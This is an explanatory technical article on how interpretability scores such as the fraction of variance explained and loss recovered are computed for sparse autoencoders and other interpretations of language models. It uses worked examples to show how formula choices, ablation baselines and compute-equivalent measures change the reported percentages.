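# How much of a neural network an interpretation explains, and how that share changes with model size

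## What it means to explain a fraction of a model

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in a large language model, so reading the model's code reveals almost nothing about why it answers as it does. Researchers instead build interpretations, which are simpler accounts of some part of the network, such as a list of concepts, a small sub-network or a sentence of English. Every such account leaves something out, and researchers usually report how much it captures as a percentage. For example, a dictionary of concepts might "explain 80% of the variance", or a circuit might "recover 90% of the behaviour". These percentages can measure very different things.

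### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the list, so at any depth the list is the sum of what the earlier layers added. The list at one layer for one token is called an activation.

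Most scores describe the activations of a single layer. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) studied a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. To interpret a figure such as "80% explained", a reader therefore first needs to know which layer of the subject model (the network under study) it describes.

The standard measure of how well a language model predicts text is its cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. These losses are averaged over a body of text, and a lower average is better.

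To find out what a part of the network contributes, researchers overwrite its activations and measure how much the loss changes. In an ablation, they replace an activation with something uninformative, such as zeros or the average activation. They can also replace it with the interpretation's approximation of it, called a reconstruction, and run the rest of the model on that. If the loss barely changes, the approximation kept most of what the later layers use.

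### Rebuilding an activation from three latents

A single entry of an activation seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to a popular hypothesis, superposition, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. An activation is then a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* as x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, where the f's are directions and nearly all of the a's are zero.

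A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to learn those directions from examples. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths, most of them zero. Each entry in the list is called a latent. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original while keeping the number of active latents low.

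An SAE's dictionary width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the number active on one token. The widest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million latents. In many designs L0 is an average, but Gao and colleagues fixed it at k by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

As a toy example, suppose activations have four entries and the token is "tribunal" in a French court ruling. Three latents are active: one for French text (strength 5, direction [0.6, 0.8, 0, 0]), one for legal vocabulary (strength 2, direction [0, 0, 1, 0]) and one for nouns that follow an article (strength 5, direction [0, 0.6, 0, 0.8]).

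| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal vocabulary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Noun after an article | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Reconstruction (sum of the three) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| True activation | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Reconstruction error (true minus rebuilt) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average activation over all text | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. To judge whether that is large, we can compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, which doesn't require the dictionary. That guess would be off by 2 in the first entry and 4 in the second, for a squared error of 4 + 16 = 20. The three latents remove 18 of that 20, so they explain 90%.

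### The general form and its four choices

Nearly every score of this kind follows the same pattern:

**explained fraction = 1 − (error of the interpretation ÷ error of a baseline)**

A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, 0 means the interpretation does no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse. In practice, researchers average both errors over many thousands of tokens before dividing.

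The formula doesn't specify four things that whoever computes the score has to choose: what to explain, how to measure error, which baseline to use, and which data to use. In the toy example, changing the baseline, the error measure, or the data changes the score considerably, even though the reconstruction stays the same. With a baseline of all zeros instead of the average, the baseline error rises from 20 to 74 and the same three latents explain 97%. With the average as baseline but plain distance instead of squared distance, they explain 68%. With squared distance again, but test text consisting only of French court rulings, the average activation would be closer to this one, for example 2, 4, 2, 5. The baseline error would then fall to 5 and the score to 60%.

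Studies differ in which tokens they score. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages throughout, so they scored only the easier early tokens that Engels and colleagues discarded. The two studies' percentages therefore can't be compared directly.

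Two people who leave these choices unstated can also seem to disagree when they don't. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and two other researchers discussed induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. One participant suggested that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of these heads. Another then proposed testing this by replacing the heads with a short program that does strict induction, and comparing the loss with that of a model whose induction heads output only their average. On that test, the estimate rose to between 10 and 20%.

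### Four things to explain

The first of the four choices, the target, does the most to determine what a score can show.

Activations are the most common target, as in the toy example. The error is usually squared distance, and the resulting score is called variance explained, although several competing formulas share that name. The score weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of how the model uses it. Anthropic has described a set of internal patterns in its model Claude, the "J-space", that are smaller in magnitude than other representations. When its researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls higher-order cognitive functions. An interpretation that missed such patterns entirely could still score well on squared error.

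Using loss as the target addresses this, because it weights each error by how much it worsens the model's predictions. Researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and count only the extra loss, since even the intact model's loss is above zero. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to ablation to zero, but they also found that the model with the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

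Behaviour on a task is a narrower target, such as choosing the right name to follow "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The interpretation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces the behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They again have to choose how to ablate. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, the first author of the SAE study, describes a test that replaces the outside components with their averages over all the training text. He calls this slightly stronger than using averages over the task's own prompts. Those averages can carry information about the task, which would overstate how much the circuit explains.

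The last target is the activity of a single unit, either a neuron or a latent, as predicted from a written description. For example, if a neuron is described as active on French text, one can use that description to predict its value on each token and compare the prediction with the actual value. Participants in the 2023 dialogue suspected that, for such neurons, the prediction error would contain much of the information the model uses. One of them argued that language models have several "French" neurons, which can hardly all be doing the same thing. A description may correctly say when a neuron is active but miss what distinguishes it from other neurons that fit the same description.

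### Two kinds of size

"Scaling" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. It can mean fitting a larger interpretation to the same subject model, for instance by widening the dictionary from 32,768 latents to 131,072, which shows how much more of that model the larger interpretation captures. It can also mean moving to a larger subject model, which shows whether networks become harder to explain as they grow.

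To study the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size. They kept the number of latents active per token (k) at 32. Autoencoders trained on larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same reconstruction error.

Researchers often change the size of the subject model and the size of the dictionary together. Korznikov and colleagues followed the common practice of giving the dictionary 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. That gave 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, with about 8 billion. This practice is sensible for training, but it makes it impossible to tell from the two SAEs' scores alone whether a difference in explained fraction comes from the subject model, the dictionary, or both. L0, the number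 of active latents, also has to be held fixed or reported, because reconstruction becomes trivial once it approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

### Reproduced is weaker than understood

The word "explained" comes from statistics, where one quantity explains some of the variance of another if knowing the first helps predict the second. A barometer reading explains some of the variance in tomorrow's rainfall, and a person can use it without knowing how weather works. The word has the same weak sense in "explained fraction", which measures how much of something an interpretation predicts or reproduces.

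An interpretation can, in principle, explain 100% of a model's activations and reveal none of their structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having a latent for each possible activation.

Korznikov and colleagues measured the gap between the variance an SAE explains and the share of true directions it recovers, using artificial activations whose true directions they had chosen themselves. Each activation had 100 entries and was built from a set of 3,200 directions, with 20 active at a time on average and some active far more often than others. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the correct width and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The directions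 they recovered were almost entirely the most frequent ones. Real activations may not be built this way, so the exact figures may not carry over. But even with the correct width and L0, which no one knows for a real model, the variance explained was a poor guide to whether the SAEs had found the true directions.

Interpretations written in plain language can have the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in a short text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The rebuilt activations explain 60 to 80% of the variance, but the descriptions sometimes contain verifiably false claims about what the subject model had read.

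*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters started an autoencoder from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one started normally, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible as statements about the text. A reader could not have told from the score that the descriptions were misleading. The experimenters suggest that the score stayed high partly because the descriptions nearly always quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

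### Who needs the number

The explained fraction matters most to researchers who hope to reverse-engineer whole networks, because the unexplained remainder shows how much they have left to explain and could contain anything. Engels and colleagues call this remainder dark matter. They note that the error seems to approach a constant above zero as dictionaries widen, so wider SAEs alone might never eliminate it.

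The required score may also be very high. A participant in the 2023 dialogue estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that captured less than 98% of its performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, but cautioned that the numbers needed checking. The missing 2% could include whatever made GPT-4 new and perhaps dangerous. Another participant found the point compelling but replied that the differences that matter for safety are probably in a few crucial places, which a partial explanation might happen to cover. Leo Gao is hopeful about full understanding and sees such scores as a way for the field to tell whether it is making progress. He also concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

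In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs that lowered approximation error, without learning what a lower but non-zero error was good for. The team now wants to judge methods by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". Nanda, who runs the team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. Introducing a 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as being that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps.

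## Measuring the share of activation variance

Comparing reconstructed activations with the originals takes the least compute of any way to score a sparse autoencoder, because the subject model only has to run up to the layer in question. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or as one minus that, the fraction of variance explained, so an FVU of 0.2 means that 80% of the variance is explained. However, researchers use different formulas for these fractions, which can give very different numbers for the same reconstructions.

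### From text to a score

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a layer, and a point within it. The residual stream after a layer and the update that the layer adds to it are different activations, with different scores.
2. Run text through the model and save the activation at that point for every token. The text should be new to the SAE. With 16,000 latents and 100,000 training activations, for example, there is one latent for every six activations, so the SAE could fit those particular activations better than others like them.
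3. Rebuild each activation with the SAE, and count the latents it used.
4. Divide the average squared error of the reconstructions by the variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from their own mean.

Activations rarely fit in memory together, so the code has to process them in batches. The safe method is to keep four running totals across all batches: the number of tokens N, the sum of the activations, the sum of their squared lengths, and the sum of the squared errors. The mean activation μ is the sum of the activations divided by N. The total variance is the sum of squared lengths minus N times the squared length of μ. Computing the ratio of squared error to variance in each batch and then averaging the ratios gives a slightly different quantity, because each batch has its own mean.

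The same steps work for any interpretation that outputs an activation, including one that rebuilds it from a written description.

### Three formulas under one name

Let xₙ be the activation at token n, x̂ₙ its reconstruction, and d the number of entries in an activation. The symbol ‖v‖² means the squared length of v. Three versions of the FVU are in circulation:

- **A, total error over total variance:** Σₙ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² ÷ Σₙ‖xₙ − μ‖²
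- **B, the average of per-token ratios:** (1/N) Σₙ (‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² ÷ ‖xₙ − μ‖²)
- **C, the average of per-dimension ratios:** (1/d) Σᵢ (Σₙ(xₙᵢ − x̂ₙᵢ)² ÷ Σₙ(xₙᵢ − μᵢ)²), where i runs over the entries of the activation

A small example shows how much they can differ. Take six activations with two entries each: (10, 0) twice, (−10, 0) twice, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0). Suppose the SAE makes a squared error of 4 on each of the four long activations, all along the first axis, and 0.5 on each of the two short ones, all along the second axis.

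The long activations have a squared length of 100, so the SAE misses 4% of each. The short ones have a squared length of 1, so it misses 50% of each. All three formulas average these two percentages, but with different weights.

| Formula | Weight on the 4% | Weight on the 50% | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400/402 | 2/402 | 4.2% |
| B | 4/6 | 2/6 | 19.3% |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 27% |

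Formula A weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, so the tokens with long activations determine nearly all of the result. Formula B weights all tokens equally, including the third of the tokens here that have short activations. Formula C weights all dimensions equally, even though the second one hardly varies.

A is the standard definition in statistics and the only one of the three that is a fraction of the total variance. But an SAE can score well on A even if it reconstructs the smaller activations badly, as this one does.

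B is unreliable for tokens close to the mean because it divides by a number close to zero. If we add two more activations, (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), each with a squared error of 0.5, A rises to only 4.5%, but B rises to more than 1,200%.

C depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate all six activations and their reconstructions by 45 degrees, the errors stay the same size, but each axis now has half the variance and half the error. C falls from 27% to 4.2%, while A and B don't change.

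### Which tools used which formula

Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, drew attention to the problem in 2025 in *StefanHex's Shortform*, his thread of short posts on LessWrong. He found that two widely used tools, the SAE training library SAELens and the SAE benchmark suite SAEBench, both computed B. He preferred A, and credited C to Josh Engels, first author of the dark matter study.

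Heimersheim had already made a mistake because of the difference. He wanted to know whether the high scores of SAEs were evidence that activations are sums of a few directions. For comparison, he ran k-means clustering on Pythia-70M, a small model whose activations have 512 entries. K-means sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with its group's average, like an SAE with only one active latent per token.

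At first the clusters seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which SAEs matched only with more than 100 active latents. But he had scored the clusters with A, while the SAE scores he took from the website Neuronpedia were computed with B. Once he used A for both, the clusters explained 72 to 87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. He concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

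Mixing the formulas is riskier than picking the wrong one. In the SAEs Heimersheim checked, A and B were roughly proportional within a layer, so either formula would rank a layer's SAEs in much the same order. But the ratio between A and B differed between layers 3 and 4, so no single factor converts B to A.

Both tools may have changed since. Heimersheim was in contact with SAEBench's developers about replacing B or offering both formulas, and expected to do the same for SAELens. SAEBench's documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also offers a frozen version that reproduces the original paper's results, so two people using SAEBench can be running different code. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard, so this affects many published figures.

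The simplest way to find out what a given release computes is to run it on the six activations above and their reconstructions. It will return an explained share of 0.958 if it computes A, 0.807 if it computes B, or 0.73 if it computes C.

### Choices that move the number

Even with the formula settled, the preparation of the data can change the score by more than the difference between two SAEs.

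**Subtracting the mean.** Heimersheim's first code measured variance from zero instead of from the mean, so any offset shared by all activations counted as explained variance. With 4,096 clusters, correcting this lowered the explained share from 80.4% to 72.0% at layer 4, and from 88.9% to 85.7% at layer 3. Engels, trying to reproduce the result, got 60% with the mean subtracted and 72% with Heimersheim's formula.

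Failing to subtract the mean activation μ when computing the total variance V divides the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 1 + ‖μ‖²/V. Heimersheim's figures imply a factor of about 1.43 at layer 4 and 1.29 at layer 3. The factor is the same for every interpretation of a given layer, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it distorts comparisons between layers or models.

**Rescaling.** Multiplying all activations by one common factor doesn't change the share, because it scales the error and the variance equally. An older version of SAELens has an option to do this, using a factor that makes the average length the square root of d. Scaling each activation to unit length can change the share, because short activations then count as much as long ones. In the six-vector example, dividing each activation and its reconstruction by the activation's length raises A from 4.2% to 19.3%, the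 same as B.

**Tokens with very large activations.** In many transformers, the first token of a passage has an activation with a much larger norm than the rest. If every passage opens with the same marker, this activation is also nearly identical across passages, so a single latent can reproduce it. Suppose a passage has 127 ordinary tokens, each at a squared distance of 1 from the mean, and the SAE leaves 30% of that distance unexplained. Suppose the first token is at a squared distance of 1,000 and the SAE leaves 0.1% unexplained. Formula A then gives 3.5% unexplained for the whole passage, but 30% without the first token. The result can therefore depend heavily on whether the calculation excludes no early tokens, one or 200.

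**Very large dimensions.** A few directions with very high variance have the same effect. The participation ratio is one way to detect them, and *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports it next to its reconstruction scores. The ratio estimates how many directions the activations effectively vary along. It is the square of the summed variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For the six vectors it is 1.01 out of a possible 2, so a high score under A mostly reflects one direction.

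The share of variance explained can vary by layer. Heimersheim's 4,096 clusters explained 85.7% at layer 3 and 72.0% at layer 4, in the same model and on the same kind of text. Raw squared errors are even harder to compare across layers, because the scale of the activations changes. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* plots the lengths of residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small, and both their average and their spread differ from layer to layer, with similar effects in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. Dividing by the variance corrects for this difference in scale. When several layers are scored together, computing a separate FVU for each prevents the layer with the largest activations from dominating the total.

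The share of variance an SAE explains depends partly on the text used to train and test it. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training uses them for whatever is common in the text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2 models using only medical text, a set of 195,000 clinical questions and answers. They explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on broad text. The gain came from covering less of what the model can do, and the model itself was no easier to explain, so a score on a narrow body of text shouldn't be used as a score for the whole model.

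Many SAEs train with a penalty on the total strength of their active latents, which keeps most latents at zero but also weakens the rest. If a latent should have strength s, training minimises (s − a)² + λa, where a is the strength it gets and λ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at a = s − λ/2, so the latent is always too weak, which makes the reconstruction too small.

This can account for much of the error. Suppose that in the six-vector example every reconstruction points in the right direction but is too short, so that (10, 0) becomes (8, 0). Multiplying all the reconstructions by 1.25 would cut A from 4.2% to 0.2%. B would fall only to 13.4%, because the reconstructions of the short activations would still be far too short. Cosine similarity, another common score, compares only directions, so it would be 1 both before and after the rescaling.

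Finding the single multiplier that minimises the error, and reporting the score with and without it, is therefore useful. If the multiplier is close to 1, the remaining error is not just due to scale.

### Why the score needs an L0 and a width

An SAE can nearly always explain more variance by using more latents per token. Heimersheim's experiment included a second comparison that shows how strong this effect is. He first described each activation by its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and then used one cluster for whatever was left. For every component he added he removed one cluster, so the dictionary always had 4,096 entries. The results for layer 4 were:

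| Components kept | Numbers used per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 72.0% |
| 10 | 11 | 76.0% |
| 50 | 51 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 101 | 86.0% |
| 200 | 201 | 91.4% |
| 500 | 501 | 99.96% |

The reconstruction in the last row is almost perfect but nearly useless, because it takes 501 numbers to describe an activation that has only 512. Similarly, an SAE that explains 90% of the variance with 200 active latents is not clearly better than one that explains 80% with 20. Researchers therefore usually plot variance explained against L0 for a family of SAEs of the same width and compare the curves.

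Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which depends on how many concepts are present, and object that such plots treat it as a free choice. They find that when L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated concepts together.

Training can favour this when the number of active latents is limited. Suppose half the tokens contain only the direction for French text, and the other half also contain the direction for legal vocabulary, always at the same strengths. If only one latent may be active per token, a correct dictionary, with one latent for each concept, can't fully reconstruct the second half. A dictionary with one latent for "French" and another for "French and legal" can reconstruct every token. It therefore scores higher, and the variance explained would not reveal that it has combined two concepts into one latent.

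Taken to the limit, this leads to Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary, which scores perfectly. Even a finite dictionary can score perfectly while losing what activations have in common. Suppose every activation is the sum of a language, a topic and a grammatical role, with 50 options for each. A dictionary of 150 latents, with three active per token, rebuilds every activation perfectly. So does a dictionary of 125,000 latents, one for each combination, with only one active per token. The larger dictionary splits French across 2,500 latents, one for each pairing of topic and role, and nothing in it indicates that these latents are related.

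A low L0 therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary is good unless its width is also modest, and neither does a modest width if L0 is close to the number of entries in the activation.

The stated width can also be misleading because some latents may never fire. *Your SAE looks solved* therefore reports the share of latents that fire at least once on the test text.

### What to report

A reader who wants to check or compare a score needs to know:

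- the subject model, the layer and the point within the layer;
- the test text, the passage length, the number of tokens, and which tokens were left out;
- the formula, the mean that the code subtracted, and any rescaling of individual activations;
- the dictionary width, the share of latents that ever fire, and the average L0 on the same tokens;
- the name and version of the software;
- how much the score varies between samples of text.

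Chanin reran SAEBench's quality metrics on a fixed SAE with different random seeds and found more noise than the field assumes. Under formula A, a few very large activations can dominate the total, so the score may change a lot if a sample happens to include more of them. Tokens from the same passage also resemble each other, so resampling whole passages gives a better estimate of the spread than resampling single tokens.

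One sentence can include most of these details. For example, Heimersheim's result could be written as "K-means with 4,096 clusters, one active per token, explains 72.0% of the variance (calculated from total error over total variance, with the mean subtracted) in the residual stream of Pythia-70M after layer 4, on 128-token passages of OpenWebText."

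## Measuring the share of the loss

Loss-based scores reflect how later layers use an activation, which variance scores do not. To compute them, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers on it, and measure the model's loss.

### Splicing in a reconstruction

The procedure takes two or three runs over the same test text.

1. Run the intact model and record its average loss, L_intact.
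2. Run it again up to the chosen layer. Pass every token's activation through the SAE, overwrite the activation with the reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on that. Record the average loss, L_spliced.
3. To express the result as a percentage, repeat the second run with an uninformative value in place of the reconstruction. Record this loss as L_ablated.

Rescaling is a common source of error. Gao and colleagues, for example, centre each activation and scale it to unit length before passing it to the SAE. Code that splices in such an SAE has to reverse both steps, or later layers will receive an activation of the wrong size. A quick test is to overwrite each activation with an exact copy of itself, which should reproduce L_intact.

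The score also depends on where the reconstruction is spliced in. Overwriting the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have added for that token, but overwriting a single layer's update leaves the rest of the sum in place, so even a poor reconstruction may raise the loss only slightly. All the scores in this section come from splicing at one point at a time. Replacing many layers at once is a harsher test because the errors can compound.

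### Loss increase and KL divergence

The simplest score is the loss increase, ΔL = L_spliced − L_intact. Because the loss is a logarithm, an increase of 0.1 means that the model's probability for the correct next token is about 10% lower on (geometric) average.

The loss increase depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss increase is zero, even though the other two probabilities are swapped.

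The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures such changes. If p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the spliced model's, the KL divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. In the example, it is 0.42. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so a report should include the order used.

Over a large body of text, the two scores would agree on average if the text followed the intact model's probabilities exactly. Real text doesn't, and a splice can even lower the loss. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that at one attention site in Gemma-7B, the model predicted the test text better with the reconstruction than without it. They traced this to a mismatch between their text and the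 text Google had trained Gemma on, and found that replacing the activations at that site with their mean also lowered the loss. The reconstruction still changed the model's predictions, and a KL divergence would have counted that change as a departure from the intact model.

### Turning the increase into a percentage

A loss increase of 0.2 is hard to judge by itself. Researchers therefore often divide it by the damage that an ablation does at the same point, which gives the loss recovered:

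**loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) ÷ (L_ablated − L_intact)**

This equals one minus the ratio of ΔL to the gap between the ablated and intact losses, so it is an explained fraction with the ablated model as its baseline.

The choice of ablation can greatly change the share of the loss that an SAE recovers. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and the spliced model 2.2. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 12.0, the SAE recovers 9.8 out of 10, or 98%. If replacing them with their average raises it only to 4.0, the same SAE recovers 1.8 out of 2, or 90%.

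Replacing activations with zeros can make a model's output worse than random, because zeros are very unlike the activations that the later layers received in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the ablated losses for several layers of Gemma-7B, whose intact loss was 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 raised the loss to 30.4. A model that guessed uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.5. A splice that reduced Gemma to uniform guessing at that layer would therefore "recover" 64% of the loss.

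Their figures also show why a score for one part of a layer is a poor guide to another part. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The table gives the losses they measured at layer 20 and adds the score an SAE would get if splicing it in raised the loss by 0.02.

| Activations overwritten | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered if ΔL = 0.02 |
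|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.9% |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 86% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 33% |

The model's predictions worsen by the same amount in every row. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the raw loss increase may be more informative for comparing parts of one model, and used it in their next paper.

### Zero or mean ablation

The same researchers used zero ablation, following earlier work at Anthropic, but considered it too weak a baseline. They argued from the case of an SAE with almost no active latents, which still outputs a constant because the decoder adds a fixed vector to every reconstruction. With mean ablation as the baseline, its score tends towards zero, as it should for an interpretation that doesn't distinguish one token from another, but with zero ablation the score stays positive. In the example with losses of 2.0, 4.0 and 12.0, outputting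 the average activation for every token would score 80% with zero ablation.

They defended their own results by pointing out that the choice of baseline makes no difference when comparing SAEs at one point in one model. The intact and ablated losses are then the same for every SAE, so switching baselines multiplies every shortfall from 100% by the same factor. In the example the factor is 5, which turns a shortfall of 2% into 10%. In a plot of loss recovered against L0, only the labels on the vertical axis would change.

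Bussmann and Leask scored ten SAEs against both baselines in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which lets us check this argument. Five of the ten are shown here.

| Subject model and layer | Dictionary width | Against zero ablation | Against mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 49,152 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
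| Pythia-410M, layer 3 | 8,192 | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 3 | 16,384 | 98.3% | 97.9% |

For all eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, the shortfall against mean ablation is between 1.4 and 1.5 times the shortfall against zero ablation, a constant factor to within rounding. For Pythia-410M, the factor is about 1.2. As a result, the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents scores slightly higher than the Pythia SAE with 8,192 latents against zero ablation, but lower against mean ablation. The choice of baseline therefore has little effect on how SAEs on the same model compare, but it can change the ranking of SAEs on different models, which is the comparison for which readers are most likely to want a percentage.

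Mean ablation is the better default for a percentage, but a report that uses it also needs to identify the text used to compute the average. Reporting the raw losses is even more useful, because readers can then compute either version of the percentage from L_intact, L_spliced and both ablated losses.

### What 98.2% meant for GPT-4

Even with mean ablation as the baseline, the percentage only measures how far a spliced model is from a badly broken one, so it can be high when the model has lost much of its ability. For example, if the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and zero ablation raises it to 12.0, replacing the model with a much weaker one that has a loss of 3.0 would score 90%.

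Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but they reported this only in a footnote, "for completeness", and objected that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score well.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" favors measuring the spliced model's loss by how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. For GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in, that was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

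The two figures are compatible because, near the frontier, a tenfold increase in compute reduces a language model's loss only slightly. That reduction is a tiny fraction of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the model's residual stream.

### Deriving the compute-equivalent score

For a series of models trained in the same way, researchers usually find that the loss L falls with training compute C along a curve of this form:

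**L = E + A·C^(−a)**

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and a are positive constants fitted to the series. Let R be the intact model's loss above E, so that R = A·C^(−a). Let C_eq be the compute that would buy a model with the spliced model's loss. That model's loss above E is R + ΔL, so:

R + ΔL = A·C_eq^(−a)

Dividing this by R = A·C^(−a) cancels A:

(R + ΔL) ÷ R = (C_eq ÷ C)^(−a)

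Raising both sides to the power −1/a gives the compute-equivalent score:

**C_eq ÷ C = (1 + ΔL/R)^(−1/a)**

If a is 0.05, the exponent is −20, so a small increase in loss lowers the score a lot. With ΔL = 0.1, the score is 1.1^(−20), or 15%, when R = 1.0, and 1.2^(−20), or 2.6%, when R = 0.5. A better model has a smaller R, so the same loss increase lowers its score more. Halving R at a = 0.05 takes about a million times more compute, so this example is extreme, but the effect has the same direction for any two models on the curve.

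The next table compares the three scores, using the earlier losses of 2.0 for the intact model, 12.0 for zero ablation and 4.0 for mean ablation, with a = 0.05.

| Loss increase | Against zero ablation | Against mean ablation | Compute-equivalent, R = 1.0 | Compute-equivalent, R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 99% | 67% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 95% | 15% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 90% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

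To keep 90% of the compute with R = 1.0, an SAE could raise the loss by only about 0.005. Its score against zero ablation would then be 99.95%, so two SAEs whose scores both round to "99%" or "100%" may differ greatly in what they preserve.

The formula also gives a rough check on the GPT-4 result. At a = 0.05, a compute-equivalent score of 10% means ΔL was about 12% of R. A loss recovered of 98.2% means ΔL was 1.8% of the gap between the ablated and intact losses. The two scores are consistent if that gap was about seven times R, for example with R = 1.5 and a gap of 10. These values are illustrative and not from OpenAI, but they are typical for a zeroed residual stream.

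### How far the score depends on the fitted curve

Neither a nor E can be observed directly. When R = 1.0 and ΔL = 0.1, changing a from 0.04 to 0.06 raises the score from 9% to 20%. The estimate of E affects the score just as much, because R is the intact loss minus E. For a model with a loss of 2.0, an E of 1.0 gives the 15% above, and an E of 1.5 gives the 2.6%.

The true uncertainty is often smaller than this suggests, because errors in a and E tend to offset each other. A curve with a higher E has to bend more sharply to pass through the same models, which requires a higher a. With E = 1.5 and a = 0.1, the score is 16%, close to the 15% from E = 1.0 and a = 0.05. For small loss increases, the score is approximately exp(−ΔL ÷ aR), where aR is the slope of the loss against the logarithm of compute at the intact model. Measured losses constrain that slope much more tightly than they constrain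 E. Refitting the whole curve to resampled sets of models is therefore a better way to estimate the uncertainty than varying a and E separately.

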